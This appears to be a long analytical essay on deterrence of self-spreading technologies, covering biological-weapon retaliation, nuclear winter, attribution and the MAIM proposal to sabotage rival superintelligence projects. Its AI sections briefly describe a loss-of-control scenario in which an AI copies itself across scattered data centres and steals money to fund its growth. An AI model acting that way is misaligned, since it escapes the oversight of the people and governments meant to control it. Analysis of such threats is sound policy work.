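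Koblentz also argues that germ weapons suit attackers better than defenders because they depend so much on surprise. He compares them to knives and sword canes, which a nineteenth-century newspaper called fit only for attack.

Martin's small probability is the chance that retaliation succeeds, while Schelling's is the chance that disaster happens at all. A rival deciding whether to attack would have to multiply the two. If it sees a 10% chance that its victim will release a pathogen and a 10% chance that the release will do the full 1,000 units of damage, its expected loss is 10, which would not deter it from seizing something worth 20. A victim is especially unlikely to release a contagious agent because it could spread back to the victim's own population, so Martin's argument is more convincing for anthrax than for a pandemic pathogen.

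Koblentz quotes Schelling calling biological weapons "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having", and disagrees. The number of states suspected of developing them rose from four in 1972 to thirteen three decades later. That is good evidence that governments want these weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons deter anyone.

### Self-assured destruction

Schelling, Kahn and Martin all start with one state threatening another, but self-deterrence needs no threat. Its best-known example outside biology is nuclear winter. Burning cities would send up black smoke. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it would block sunlight and cool the climate for years.

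In the 1980s the astrophysicist Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter could ruin the United States even if it won a nuclear war and suffered little retaliation. Robock and Toon (2012) named this idea in *Self-assured destruction* and argued that a Russian or American attack could be suicidal even after the arms reductions then planned. A war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities could make the world colder than it was in the Little Ice Age and cut harvests in parts of the United States and China by about 20% for four years.

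If this is right, a first strike fails even if it destroys every enemy missile, because blowback (S) alone would exceed the gain (B) in the earlier inequality. Whether it is right depends largely on how much smoke rises high enough.

The US National Academies reviewed the evidence on how nuclear war would affect the climate in June 2025. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) explains that studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but disagree about whether fires would lift that much soot so high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have mostly doubted them. Ross blames institutional interests for much of this split but accepts that the uncertainties are real.

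The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) does not decide between them. It sets out four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but does not estimate the cooling from any of them. It criticises some earlier studies for assuming that states would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. It finds the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. In a webinar reported in Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said that only the larger exchanges would be likely to have global effects, and that the effects of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances.

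Robock has not softened his position. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) cites estimates that smoke from even a war between India and Pakistan would cut world production of the main crops by about 12% in the first year. After a full war between the United States and Russia, about 6 billion people could starve, assuming that international food trade stops completely. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites other research in which continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid prevent many or even all of the famine deaths, but also studies that forecast severe disruption of trade. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

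At present the case for self-assured destruction is much stronger for a war with thousands of warheads than for a strike with a few. A government considering one or two explosions could reasonably expect no nuclear winter. Fear of retaliation already discourages the enormous attacks that would most reliably bring ruin on the attacker.

### Whether self-deterrence has restrained nuclear states

Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) make this case in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*. Their best evidence is statements by the two superpowers' leaders. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan compared nuclear war to a volcanic eruption that had brought summer snow in the nineteenth century, and called a nuclear winter possible. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The world's nuclear arsenal has since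 shrunk by a factor of more than six.

These remarks show that the idea reached both men and may have encouraged them to cut their arsenals, but not that it ever stopped anyone from using a nuclear weapon. Robock and colleagues go further and say that widespread awareness of nuclear winter has kept nuclear states from using their weapons. But no state had used one in the 38 years before scientists published the first nuclear-winter results in 1983, so something else must have restrained them for most of the Cold War.

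War planning also shows little sign of self-deterrence. The 2026 article reports that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war cover blast and some fallout but leave out effects on the climate. According to Ross, almost every nuclear-armed state is modernising or expanding its arsenal. Leaders may still dread nuclear war in ways their plans don't show, but that dread is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, since attacking another nuclear power would risk both retaliation and shared ruin.

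Leaders may find a pathogen's blowback easier to believe in than nuclear winter. Nuclear winter is a forecast from computer models, whereas every government has recently watched a disease cross its borders. But a leader may hope that a vaccine will keep the disease out, and nothing comparable would protect a country's harvests from a nuclear winter.

Robock and colleagues report that some nuclear strategists do not want their own side to dwell on self-deterrence. These strategists worry that too much attention to the humanitarian effects of nuclear war would signal that the United States might hold back its weapons out of concern for the climate. According to Ross, the Los Alamos climate scientist Manvendra Dubey raised a related concern with the National Academies committee in 2023, saying that the United States is open-minded and guided by science but other nations are not. If he is right,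 fear of nuclear winter would restrain the United States and leave its rivals freer to attack.

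## The case for answering a release with other weapons

A state can punish a biological attack without keeping biological weapons of its own. Bombs, nuclear missiles, trade sanctions and criminal trials can all hurt an attacker, and none of them will start a second epidemic at home. In the two-move game above, State B would have lost another 40 units by replying in kind. If it would lose only 5 by launching an air strike, and the strike might discourage State A from attacking again, State A has to take the threat more seriously.

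In *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (2021), Al Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, argues that the United States should continue to deter biological attacks mainly by threatening punishment. Presidents have relied on this threat since the Second World War. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) recounts that in 1943 Franklin Roosevelt declared that the United States would use such weapons only if its enemies used them first. After Nixon gave up germ weapons, the United States threatened nuclear retaliation instead. Mauroni sees no good alternative, because there are too many possible agents and too many unprotected cities for defences to convince an attacker that an attack would fail.

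*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, published by the US National Defense University in March 2026, describes American policy differently. Based on interviews with specialists and two workshops, it concludes that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological weapons and relies more on denial than on penalizing attackers. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a commentary from the same university, explains that this is a problem because detectors may miss a new agent and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Meanwhile, the attack does its damage and the attacker faces few consequences.

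Both descriptions can be accurate, because Mauroni writes mainly about what presidents have threatened, while the NDU researchers write about what the government has built, practised and communicated. A threat of punishment can remain official policy for fifty years while most of the money goes to medicine and detectors.

The framework's recommendations fall under three headings: preparing the armed forces and improving disease surveillance, limiting rivals' access to expertise and sensitive data, and tracing attacks so that the government can hold the attackers accountable. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes the launch, where the Pentagon official in charge of biological defence policy warned that users of biological weapons "will regret their choice". He mentioned a wide range of possible responses without committing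 the government to any.

### When the United States might reply with nuclear weapons

American presidents long refused to rule out a nuclear reply to a biological attack. According to the Arms Control Association, they kept that option open until 2010 even against members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Obama administration then promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept to the treaty. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that if such a state used chemical or biological weapons, it would face "a devastating conventional military response", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also reserved the right to change the policy. In 2018 the Trump administration kept the promise but said that new non-nuclear technologies might justify amending it.

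The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) sets out the policy now in force. It repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the NPT. For every other state, nuclear weapons may still help to deter "a narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. The policy does not name biological attacks, although elsewhere the review describes Russia and China as likely to have capabilities relevant to biological warfare. In principle, a devastating biological attack by Russia, China or North Korea could bring a nuclear response, but one by a non-nuclear state that kept to the NPT should not. The Biden administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided that its rivals' non-nuclear weapons made this too risky.

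In 2026 the Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Two senior officials confirmed in August that declared policy would not change, according to the association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). One of them, Elbridge Colby, wants more limited nuclear options because a president might refuse to order a strike whose consequences were far out of proportion to the dispute.

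Colby was talking about regional wars, but his objection also applies to biological attacks. Few people would expect a president to destroy a city because an anthrax attack had killed several hundred Americans. A smaller nuclear weapon would make the threat more believable but also easier to carry out.

*Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) lists Britain, France and Russia alongside the United States as nuclear powers that keep such options open. Britain makes much the same promise to non-nuclear members of the NPT, but explicitly reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if chemical or biological threats make it necessary.

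### Iraq in 1991

The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known test of such a threat. Shortly before the fighting began, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva with a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. According to a commentary on MTV Lebanon's website (2013), the letter warned Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields. Baker added that the United States had the means to take revenge and remove the Iraqi government. In July 1990, an Israeli minister had said that Israel would answer a chemical attack in kind.

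Iraq had biological weapons it could have used despite these warnings. It later told United Nations inspectors that it had filled 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. None of these spreads from person to person, so Iraq had little reason to fear that an attack on a distant city would spread back to its own people. Yet every missile it fired at Israel carried conventional explosives. In 1995 Aziz told the inspectors that Iraq had understood Baker's warning as a nuclear threat and had held back because of it.

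An analysis from the Federation of American Scientists also credits the threat of retaliation with keeping Iraq from attacking Israel with chemical weapons. Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles, and a chemical attack would have been a strong provocation. Iraq wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war because that might have split the coalition of Western and Arab states.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, although Bush's letter had forbidden that too. Saddam may have judged that burning oil would bring a milder punishment than using nerve gas, but the letter clearly did not deter him from everything it forbade. Israel's nuclear weapons also did not stop him from bombarding Israeli cities, which is one of the puzzles that *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* sets out to explain.

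Saddam may also have been saving the weapons for an emergency. According to Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, captured Iraqi records show him agreeing to chemical warheads only in case of "great necessity", which fits the emergency launch orders described earlier. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but stopped well short of Baghdad, so that emergency never came.

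The captured records show that Iraq feared a nuclear strike enough to practise evacuating Baghdad. But Golov (2017), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, used such records to test many explanations for why Iraq spared Israel, and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played a minimal part. Aziz's account also deserves some caution, because a government may find it less embarrassing to blame a nuclear threat than to admit that its weapons were unreliable or its plans confused.

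The nuclear part of the threat was a bluff. Baker later wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation, and that he himself had deliberately left Aziz with the opposite impression. If the nuclear threat worked, then a threat can deter even when the government making it doesn't intend to carry it out.

But Iraq is a poor guide to anonymous attacks. Radar and satellites would have shown within minutes where a missile came from, so *p*, the chance of being identified and punished, was close to 1. At most, the war shows that a large enough punishment can restrain a leader who is almost certain to be caught.

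### Tracing an outbreak to a government

If people simply start falling ill, the victim has much more to establish before it can punish anyone.

A state must first decide whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Nearly all outbreaks are natural, so even a good test will raise many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 suspicious outbreaks is an attack, and a laboratory test recognises 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of natural outbreaks. Out of 1,000 outbreaks, the test will flag about one attack and ten natural ones, so the chance that a flagged outbreak is an attack is less than one in ten. Other evidence, such as an intercepted order or outbreaks that begin in several distant cities on the same day, can raise that chance a great deal.

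Accidents also complicate the case for retaliation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military institute in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak among civilians. The spores came from a weapons programme, but their release was not an attack. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an illegal offensive programme.

Covid-19 shows how long even this first question can stay open. In 2021 the US intelligence agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, but they could not agree whether it first reached people from an animal or through a laboratory incident. Several years of further argument have not settled the matter. Siegmann takes the dispute as a sign that an attack would be hard to trace. The comparison is imperfect because a secret attack, unlike a natural spillover, would involve planners, orders and deliveries that spies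 might discover. But an attacker would also work much harder to destroy the evidence.

If the outbreak looks deliberate, investigators have to find the laboratory it came from. They can compare the germ's genetic sequence with those of known strains and look for signs of engineering. But laboratories share strains, so a match may not identify the source, and investigators can't find a match without a sample or record to compare. In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Biberman counts at least 69 laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, including those under construction or planned. Of the 27 countries known to have such laboratories, only one had effective oversight of research with both peaceful and military uses.

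Investigators who find the laboratory still may not know who gave the order. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years tracing them to a flask in a US Army laboratory, and concluded that one scientist there had acted alone. If an attack were traced to a foreign government's laboratory, that government could blame a thief or a rogue employee, and the claim might be true.

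The victim also needs enough confidence to act, and needs it fairly soon. Public anger will probably peak in the first weeks, when there is the least evidence. By the time investigators are sure, the government may have changed, the attacker may have destroyed its records, and allies may have lost interest in a confrontation. Allies will also want proof, which the victim may not be able to provide without exposing its spies.

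The chance of punishment is the chance that the victim gets through all of these stages. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an 80% chance that investigators will recognise the attack as deliberate, a 70% chance that they will then find the laboratory, an 80% chance that they will tie it to the government, and a 70% chance that the victim will then act. Multiplied together, these give

p = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

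Each stage is likely to succeed, but the attacker can still expect to escape punishment about two times in three. This invented example gives almost the same *p* as the pathogen case in the earlier table.

If new engineering methods made an attack harder to recognise and to trace, halving the first two figures, *p* would fall to about 0.08. With a punishment of 100 and no blowback, the expected loss from attacking would drop from 31 to 8. An attacker that hoped to gain 10 would then go ahead unless the risk of blowback deterred it.

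Biberman expects something like this to happen. She argues that "genetic weapons" would be nearly impossible to deter, because they could take countless forms, might go undetected and might be impossible to attribute. She concludes that only an ambitious new system of international control can prevent a genetic arms race.

The variety of these weapons is a serious problem for defenders, who have to prepare vaccines and detectors for agents they have never seen. It matters less for punishment, since a victim doesn't have to predict a weapon to find out who used it. An unusual engineered germ might even be easier to trace than a common natural one, if only a few laboratories had the skill to make it. Her case against punishment therefore depends mostly on whether attribution is as hopeless as she thinks.

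### Partial evidence and graded punishments

Gregory Lewis, in the collection that Paxton edited, is less pessimistic. He regards attribution as a partial deterrent, and thinks that openness about biological research is necessary but not sufficient for it. An attacker may hold back without being certain of getting caught. In the inequality, a 31% chance of a punishment of 100 outweighs any gain below 31.

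How much certainty the victim needs depends on the punishment. Suppose that punishing the right country is worth G to the victim and punishing an innocent one costs it H. If the victim's confidence in its suspect is q, punishment makes sense when

qG > (1 − q)H, or equivalently q > H/(G + H)

If mistaken sanctions do as much harm as correct ones do good, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure before imposing them. If mistaken air strikes do four times as much harm as correct ones do good, it needs to be more than 80% sure. For a nuclear strike the ratio might be 99 to 1, so the victim would need to be more than 99% sure.

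An attacker can therefore expect the harshest punishments to be the least likely. The table shows how this could affect deterrence, again with invented numbers.

| Punishment | Confidence needed | Chance that the evidence is strong enough (p) | Cost to attacker (C) | Expected cost (pC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 50% | 0.6 | 15 | 9 |
| Air strikes | 80% | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |
| Nuclear strike | 99% | 0.01 | 500 | 5 |

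If the attacker expects to gain 10 and fears no blowback, only the threat of air strikes deters it. The nuclear threat is the most frightening but deters the least, because the evidence will almost never justify carrying it out. If getting near-certain proof were easier, with a 10% chance of success, the attacker's expected loss from the nuclear threat would be 50, and it would deter the most.

A victim can also threaten to use whichever punishment its evidence supports. The attacker would then face a 1% chance of a nuclear strike, a 29% chance of air strikes and a 30% chance of sanctions. Its expected loss would be about 27, more than under any of the three threats alone. Even weak evidence can lead to some punishment under this policy, which is a good reason for governments to prepare mild punishments as well as severe ones.

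### Arranging the punishment beforehand

Governments can also raise *p* without better forensic science, by becoming more likely to act on what they find. If the chance of action in the earlier example rises from 70% to 90%, *p* rises from 0.31 to 0.40.

Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend accountability measures partly for this reason. They want a state considering biological weapons to expect that developing them would be economically and politically unbearable.

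Amanda Moodie Muldowney, in the same collection, examines what penalties could follow a violation. She warns that attribution harms the victim and the rest of the world as well as the violator. A country that accuses a major trading partner may lose trade, and its allies may have to choose sides. Each government then has an incentive to describe the evidence as inconclusive and leave the punishment to others. Moodie Muldowney considers options both inside and outside the existing treaty system, and expects building one with real force to take long, deliberate effort.

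Siegmann suggests starting with Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets members call a meeting to discuss suspected violations. She proposes that accusers publish their questions in advance, use open evidence that others can check, and bring in independent experts. Such a meeting could help persuade other governments to act, though it cannot convict anyone. A smaller group of states could then coordinate their response, as a partnership already does for chemical weapons.

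Prepared penalties are of little use if nobody can investigate a release. According to War on the Rocks, the Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or eliminate several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate and the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. The Air Force centre that Mauroni directed closed in 2025. These cuts are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's promise to trace attackers and make them regret their choice.

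### The danger of punishing the wrong country

Suspicions about biological weapons are often wrong. Paxton and Yassif cite a study by Seth Carus of the 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915. He judged that 23 had a programme or probably did, 3 only considered one, and the other 18, about two in five, probably never had one. The error rate was even higher in Geis and Hailes's war games, where most players blamed the wrong actor.

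False accusations add to the confusion. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were planning to spread diseases through migrating birds, and during the pandemic Chinese officials suggested that Covid-19 had leaked from a US Army laboratory. Biberman fears that repeated false alarms will make governments slower to respond to a real attack. A government that believes its own propaganda might instead react too quickly, mistaking a natural outbreak for the attack it had been predicting.

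Pilch and Pomper warn that such a mistake could lead to nuclear escalation. They are especially concerned about Asia and the Pacific, where most of the recent outbreaks with a global impact began and where several nuclear powers face one another.

A nuclear power has time to avoid this mistake. An epidemic would not sink its submarines, so the country could wait months for better evidence and still be able to retaliate, though waiting may be very hard politically. The 2022 posture review also requires human involvement in every step of a decision to use nuclear weapons.

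The political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) thinks that nuclear threats make waiting harder, a problem he calls a "commitment trap". If a president threatens a nuclear reply and an enemy uses biological weapons anyway, the president may feel compelled to carry out the threat to protect the country's reputation and his own. This pressure makes the threat both believable and dangerous.

For example, suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 4% chance of a biological attack and a 5% chance that the victim would answer it with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of a nuclear reply is then 0.2%. A threat might halve the chance of an attack to 2% but raise the chance of a nuclear reply to an attack to 50%. The overall chance of a nuclear reply would then be 1%, five times as high. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how many people the biological attack and the nuclear reply would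 each kill. It looks hard to justify for anthrax and more defensible for a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions, although blowback already discourages a state from releasing such a pathogen.

Siegmann would give up the nuclear threat. She cites the problem of attribution, and argues that threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks weakens the taboo on nuclear use while Western governments are condemning Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. Her argument is strongest for attackers without nuclear weapons, whom the United States could punish severely by conventional means. Air strikes on Russia or China could start a nuclear war. The victim might have to settle for sanctions and public exposure, and both countries have already withstood a good deal of both.

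## The case for threatening to stop dangerous AI development

Retaliation comes after a release, when a self-spreading technology may already be out of control. A state could instead threaten to act earlier, while its rival is still building the technology. The best-known plan for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

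MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state close to building it would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. A state that kept control might quickly invent weapons that left other countries defenceless, for example by finding their nuclear submarines. If the state lost control, the AI might copy itself across scattered data centres and steal money to fund its own growth, which would threaten every country, including the one that built it.

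Loss of control is the AI equivalent of blowback. Blowback should deter most governments from using a pathogen because they would gain little from an attack. Superintelligence, however, might bring lasting dominance, and Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

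They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

### The ladder of sabotage

Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage such a project in escalating steps. They would begin by spying on it. They could then secretly spoil its training runs, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and bomb them. After that, they could widen the conflict, including by threatening things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

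They also think a state could not easily protect itself. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it. They conclude that each leading power's AI projects are already exposed to the other powers, and that MAIM describes a situation that exists without any treaty.

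To keep that situation stable, rivals would tell each other how they would respond to different kinds of AI project, and build data centres far from cities. They would avoid fortifying the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and allow inspections so that nobody mistook an ordinary chatbot service for a bid for dominance. Eventually they might share off-switches.

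### Acting before the harm is visible

In the two-move game above, State B's threat failed because B had already suffered its loss when its turn came. Under MAIM, B moves first and can still prevent its loss, so it has good reason to carry out its threat, and A has good reason to believe it. In this respect, MAIM's threat is more credible than a threat to retaliate with a pathogen.

But B has to act on a forecast, because sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, whereas anyone can see a nuclear explosion. If the sabotage succeeds, nobody will ever find out whether the project was dangerous.

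States have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That campaign shows that governments sometimes carry out preventive attacks, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

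### What a rival can see

A state can't sabotage a project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories. Spying on them would create its own tension, since a spy who can monitor a rival's work can often steal it too.

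Arnold worries about two errors. China might buy a large number of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might attack because it mistook the purchase for a bid for superintelligence. Or American spies might miss a new design until China had already won.

Under the earlier formula for the confidence a state needs, H/(G + H), a frightened government may prefer to risk attacking a harmless project than to miss a real bid for dominance. With the invented figures for a nuclear reply to a biological attack, the state had to be 99% sure. But if the benefit of stopping a real bid for dominance is 900 (G) and the harm from attacking a harmless project is 100 (H), the state should act when it is only 10% sure, so it would attack projects it thought were probably harmless. Arnold fears that rivals would expect this and feel pressure to strike first.

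Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. It might, but it also gives them a reason to hide their most advanced work. Arnold expects both sides to use secrecy and disinformation. A state would be open about its work only if it trusted its rival to leave harmless projects alone. Arnold still considers MAIM a necessary starting point and wants states to track more signs of progress, including new algorithms, skilled staff and energy use.

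### Where to draw the line

Even a state that could see everything its rivals were doing would have to decide when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the "red line", the point at which a state would respond. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the line must be easy to monitor and communicate.

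Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond. A rival could also approach the line in many small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they build it, and a foreign government would find this even harder.

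Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the US might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

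The power grid is a weak comparison, partly because other things may have prevented such an attack. A vague line can work when both sides would recognise a serious violation. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory's research could speed up tenfold without any outward sign.

MIRI also finds the argument circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat. They could instead threaten other targets, such as a rival's ordinary industries, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

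MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but stopping there would delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could agree on earlier lines if a recursion proved too fast. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much useful AI to give up so that outsiders can see when the line is crossed.

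### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Developers can also return to an earlier saved version of a sabotaged model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. A few games are weak evidence, because how well sabotage works in them depends on the players and the rules.

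Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND on a related problem. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Suppose a superintelligence project costs 50 units and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded. A government that cares only about the expected result will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95%. Suppose it also sees a 20% chance of losing control of the finished AI, for a loss of 2,000. Finishing is then worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and any chance of sabotage above 87.5% will deter it. If it puts the chance of losing control at one in three, finishing is worth nothing and no sabotage is needed. Convincing a rival that it might lose control could deter it as much as threatening its data centres.

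Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a rival completely. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest research. Its response to mild sabotage would also show how determined it was. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but gaining time is a weaker result than the stalemate that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

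Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so leave an American project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the race itself creates most of the danger. But they also cite America's vague nuclear threat as an example of successful deterrence, and if that threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too.

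Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons and the rival may never suspect an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. That is true only if the rival suspects sabotage, because a rival that blames a software fault will fix it and carry on.

Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

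### Whether leaders must already believe in it

Nuclear deterrence developed after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. Nobody can show what a superintelligence could do in the same way without creating the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government will hold back only if it expects sabotage, and it will expect sabotage only if it thinks its rivals regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that doesn't realise its rivals see AI this way may continue with a project it considers normal business and find itself in a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people now see training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

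Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, say that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rivals' AI projects or prepare attacks on them. They also expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both points are plausible, but an agency can prepare an attack without its own country's leaders thinking much about AI, let alone the rival's leaders. Deterrence requires the rival's leaders to know about the threat before they decide to go ahead with a project.

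Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers make dangerous systems without huge data centres, and sabotaging data centres won't stop that progress. They remain undecided about MAIM, because an unrestrained race might carry as much risk of nuclear war as MAIM does. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

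A state could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other governments. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that America will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy the rival's government. The overall danger is 15%, above the 10% at which the state in the earlier example would attack. If reassurance lowered the 50% to 20%, the overall danger would be 6% and the rival would wait.

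Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust such assurances. Patell and Guest agree that reassuring a rival would be hard, because a country that suddenly became dominant would have much more to gain from breaking its word, and a later government might have different aims. But the reassurance doesn't have to be complete if the rival is uncertain to begin with. A greater limitation is that it addresses only deliberate conquest, and even a sincere promise not to attack anyone would do little to reassure a rival if the AI might escape.

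### Whether the same threat suits biology

The largest AI projects need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat and show up in satellite images. A germ laboratory may take up only a few rooms, and it can look like a vaccine laboratory even from the inside because, as Koblentz points out, the two use much of the same equipment. A government would therefore have far less evidence on which to base a preventive attack on a germ laboratory.

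The attack could also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Unlike bombing a data centre, which stops the computers inside, bombing a laboratory that holds a contagious pathogen might release the pathogen. An attack with a 5% chance of causing a release reduces the danger only if the laboratory would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of causing one. A government is unlikely to release a pathogen deliberately, because it could infect the government's own people, so most of that chance has to come from accidents and theft. The rival might also rebuild the laboratory in a hurry, with worse safety.

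An attack on a pathogen project would be safest before the pathogen existed, but there would be very little to detect at that stage. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so destroying an early project could not release any, but the early work might also look like ordinary research. An attack on an AI project can also come too late, because destroying a data centre won't remove an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere. That attack would merely fail, but a late attack on a germ laboratory could start an epidemic.

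Covert sabotage is hardly safer, because tampering with a laboratory could damage the equipment that contains its pathogens, whereas spoiling an AI training run wastes money. The remaining options are spying, public exposure, sanctions and limits on supplies. These are weaker threats, but they may be enough to deter many governments, because a pandemic pathogen offers a state much less than superintelligence might.

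### Agreed limits

AI developers could also agree to stop at certain points. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects such voluntary pauses, arguing that militaries want the most dangerous capabilities and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.
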